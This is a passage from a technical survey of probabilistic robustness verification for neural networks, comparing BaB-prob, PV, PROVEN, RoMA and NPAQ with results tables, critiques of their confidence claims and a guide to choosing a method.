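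BaB-prob uses linear bounds like PROVEN's but tightens them by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU is linear on either side of 0, so the algorithm picks a ReLU and treats the two sides as separate cases. For each case, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the case occurs and the network gives an acceptable output.

Summing the bounds over all cases gives a range for 1 − p. The region passes if the whole range is at or above 1 − ε and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise, the algorithm further splits the case with the widest range. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so with exact probabilities the process must end with a correct answer. PV also splits the problem into cases, but by dividing the input region instead of the ReLUs.

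*BaB-prob* compares the methods at ε = 0.05 with a limit of 120 seconds per task, using 30 images per network for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each method reached a decision. For BaB-prob, it gives the result from the better of its two rules for choosing a ReLU.

| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 7% | 7% | 57% |
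| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 64 channels | 37% | 0% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% |

PV does best when there are only a few inputs to divide, and BaB-prob does best when there are hundreds or thousands. These tasks were easier than a full robustness question, since each considered only one randomly chosen wrong label. The noise was also very weak, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 of a grey level for MNIST and 0.04 for CIFAR-10 if pixels run from 0 to 1.

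These experiments provide little evidence about rare failures, because at ε = 0.05 plain sampling can pass a region after 135 draws without a failure. BaB-prob also relies on sampling itself. The probability of a case is slow to compute exactly because it depends on many linear inequalities at once, so BaB-prob estimates it from 100,000 random draws. These draws take little compute because they don't run the network, but their number limits how small ε can be. By the paper's confidence formula, 100,000 draws can't support a pass with 99.99% confidence when ε is below about 6 × 10⁻⁵, even if every draw is favourable.

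The reported confidence is also too high in principle. The formula covers one check, but the program checks after every split, so it has repeated chances to stop on a lucky estimate. The experiments count a decision as a success even if its confidence is still below 99.99% when the program ends, although more than 99.5% of the decisions were above that level.

### Fitting a distribution to the scores

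*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates small failure probabilities from a modest number of samples by assuming a distribution for the network's confidence scores. It records the runner-up label's confidence on each random input and tests whether these values look normally distributed. If they don't, it transforms them and tests again. It then fits a normal curve and calculates the area under it beyond the point of failure.

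Suppose 1,000 draws give runner-up scores with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails when the score exceeds 0.5. This threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, so the fitted normal curve gives a p of 10⁻⁹. Even if the scores are normal, the fitted mean and standard deviation are uncertain enough that p could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁹.

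If the scores are not normally distributed, the error can be far larger. Suppose one input in 10,000 behaves differently from the rest and fails. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 90% chance of containing no such input, in which case the normality test cannot detect the problem. RoMA would then estimate p at 10⁻⁹ when the true value is 10⁻⁴. Without the normality assumption, 1,000 draws with no failures support only p < 0.7% at β = 0.001.

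In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) applied RoMA to two versions of BERT that classify sentences as positive or negative. They replaced words with similar ones, producing up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 sentences. The scores looked normally distributed for 81.60% of the sentences with one version and 75.07% with the other. When they used typing errors instead, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation.

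The estimates for typing errors were still close. For the better version, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% from a sample of 500 sentences, and trying every single-character replacement in all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61%. But about 5% of those inputs fail, so the sample contained plenty of failures and the estimate depended little on the far tail of the curve.

Levy and colleagues also compared RoMA with an exact counting method on six small networks and reported errors of at most about one percentage point. The networks' failure rates ranged from 10.6%, which RoMA estimated as 9.64%, to 95.35%. An error of one percentage point is as large as the whole limit when ε is 0.01, and none of these comparisons tested an estimate near 10⁻⁹.

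### Choosing a method

For a user with access to the weights, a worst-case verifier is the best first choice, because a proof of worst-case robustness holds for every ε. If the verifier times out on a large network, splitting is the most practical choice for a very small ε, but its false pass rate depends on how well the random changes explore the region.

The table leaves out RoMA because a fitted curve can't establish whether the proportion of failures is within ε when ε is far below what the number of samples can support. It also leaves out Mangal and colleagues' algorithm, which has no published tests.

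| Access needed | Network | ε | Method | Strength of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | any size | 10⁻⁶ or above | plain sampling | false pass rate of β |
| Labels | any size | below 10⁻⁶ | plain sampling on many machines | false pass rate of β |
| Class scores | any size | below 10⁻⁶ | splitting, as in Tit and colleagues | false pass rate of β if replacements are independent |
| Weights | any that the verifier can settle | any | worst-case verifier | certain |
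| Weights | fully connected, tested up to about 10,000 neurons | any | PROVEN, with bounded independent noise | certain, but often only at small radii |
| Weights | binarized, tested up to about 50,000 parameters | any | NPAQ | chosen error probability |
| Weights | ReLU, tested up to 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | about 10⁻⁴ or above, tested at 0.05 | BaB-prob | depends on sampling within each case |
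| Weights | about 5 inputs or fewer | tested at 0.05 | PV | certain, according to *BaB-prob* |
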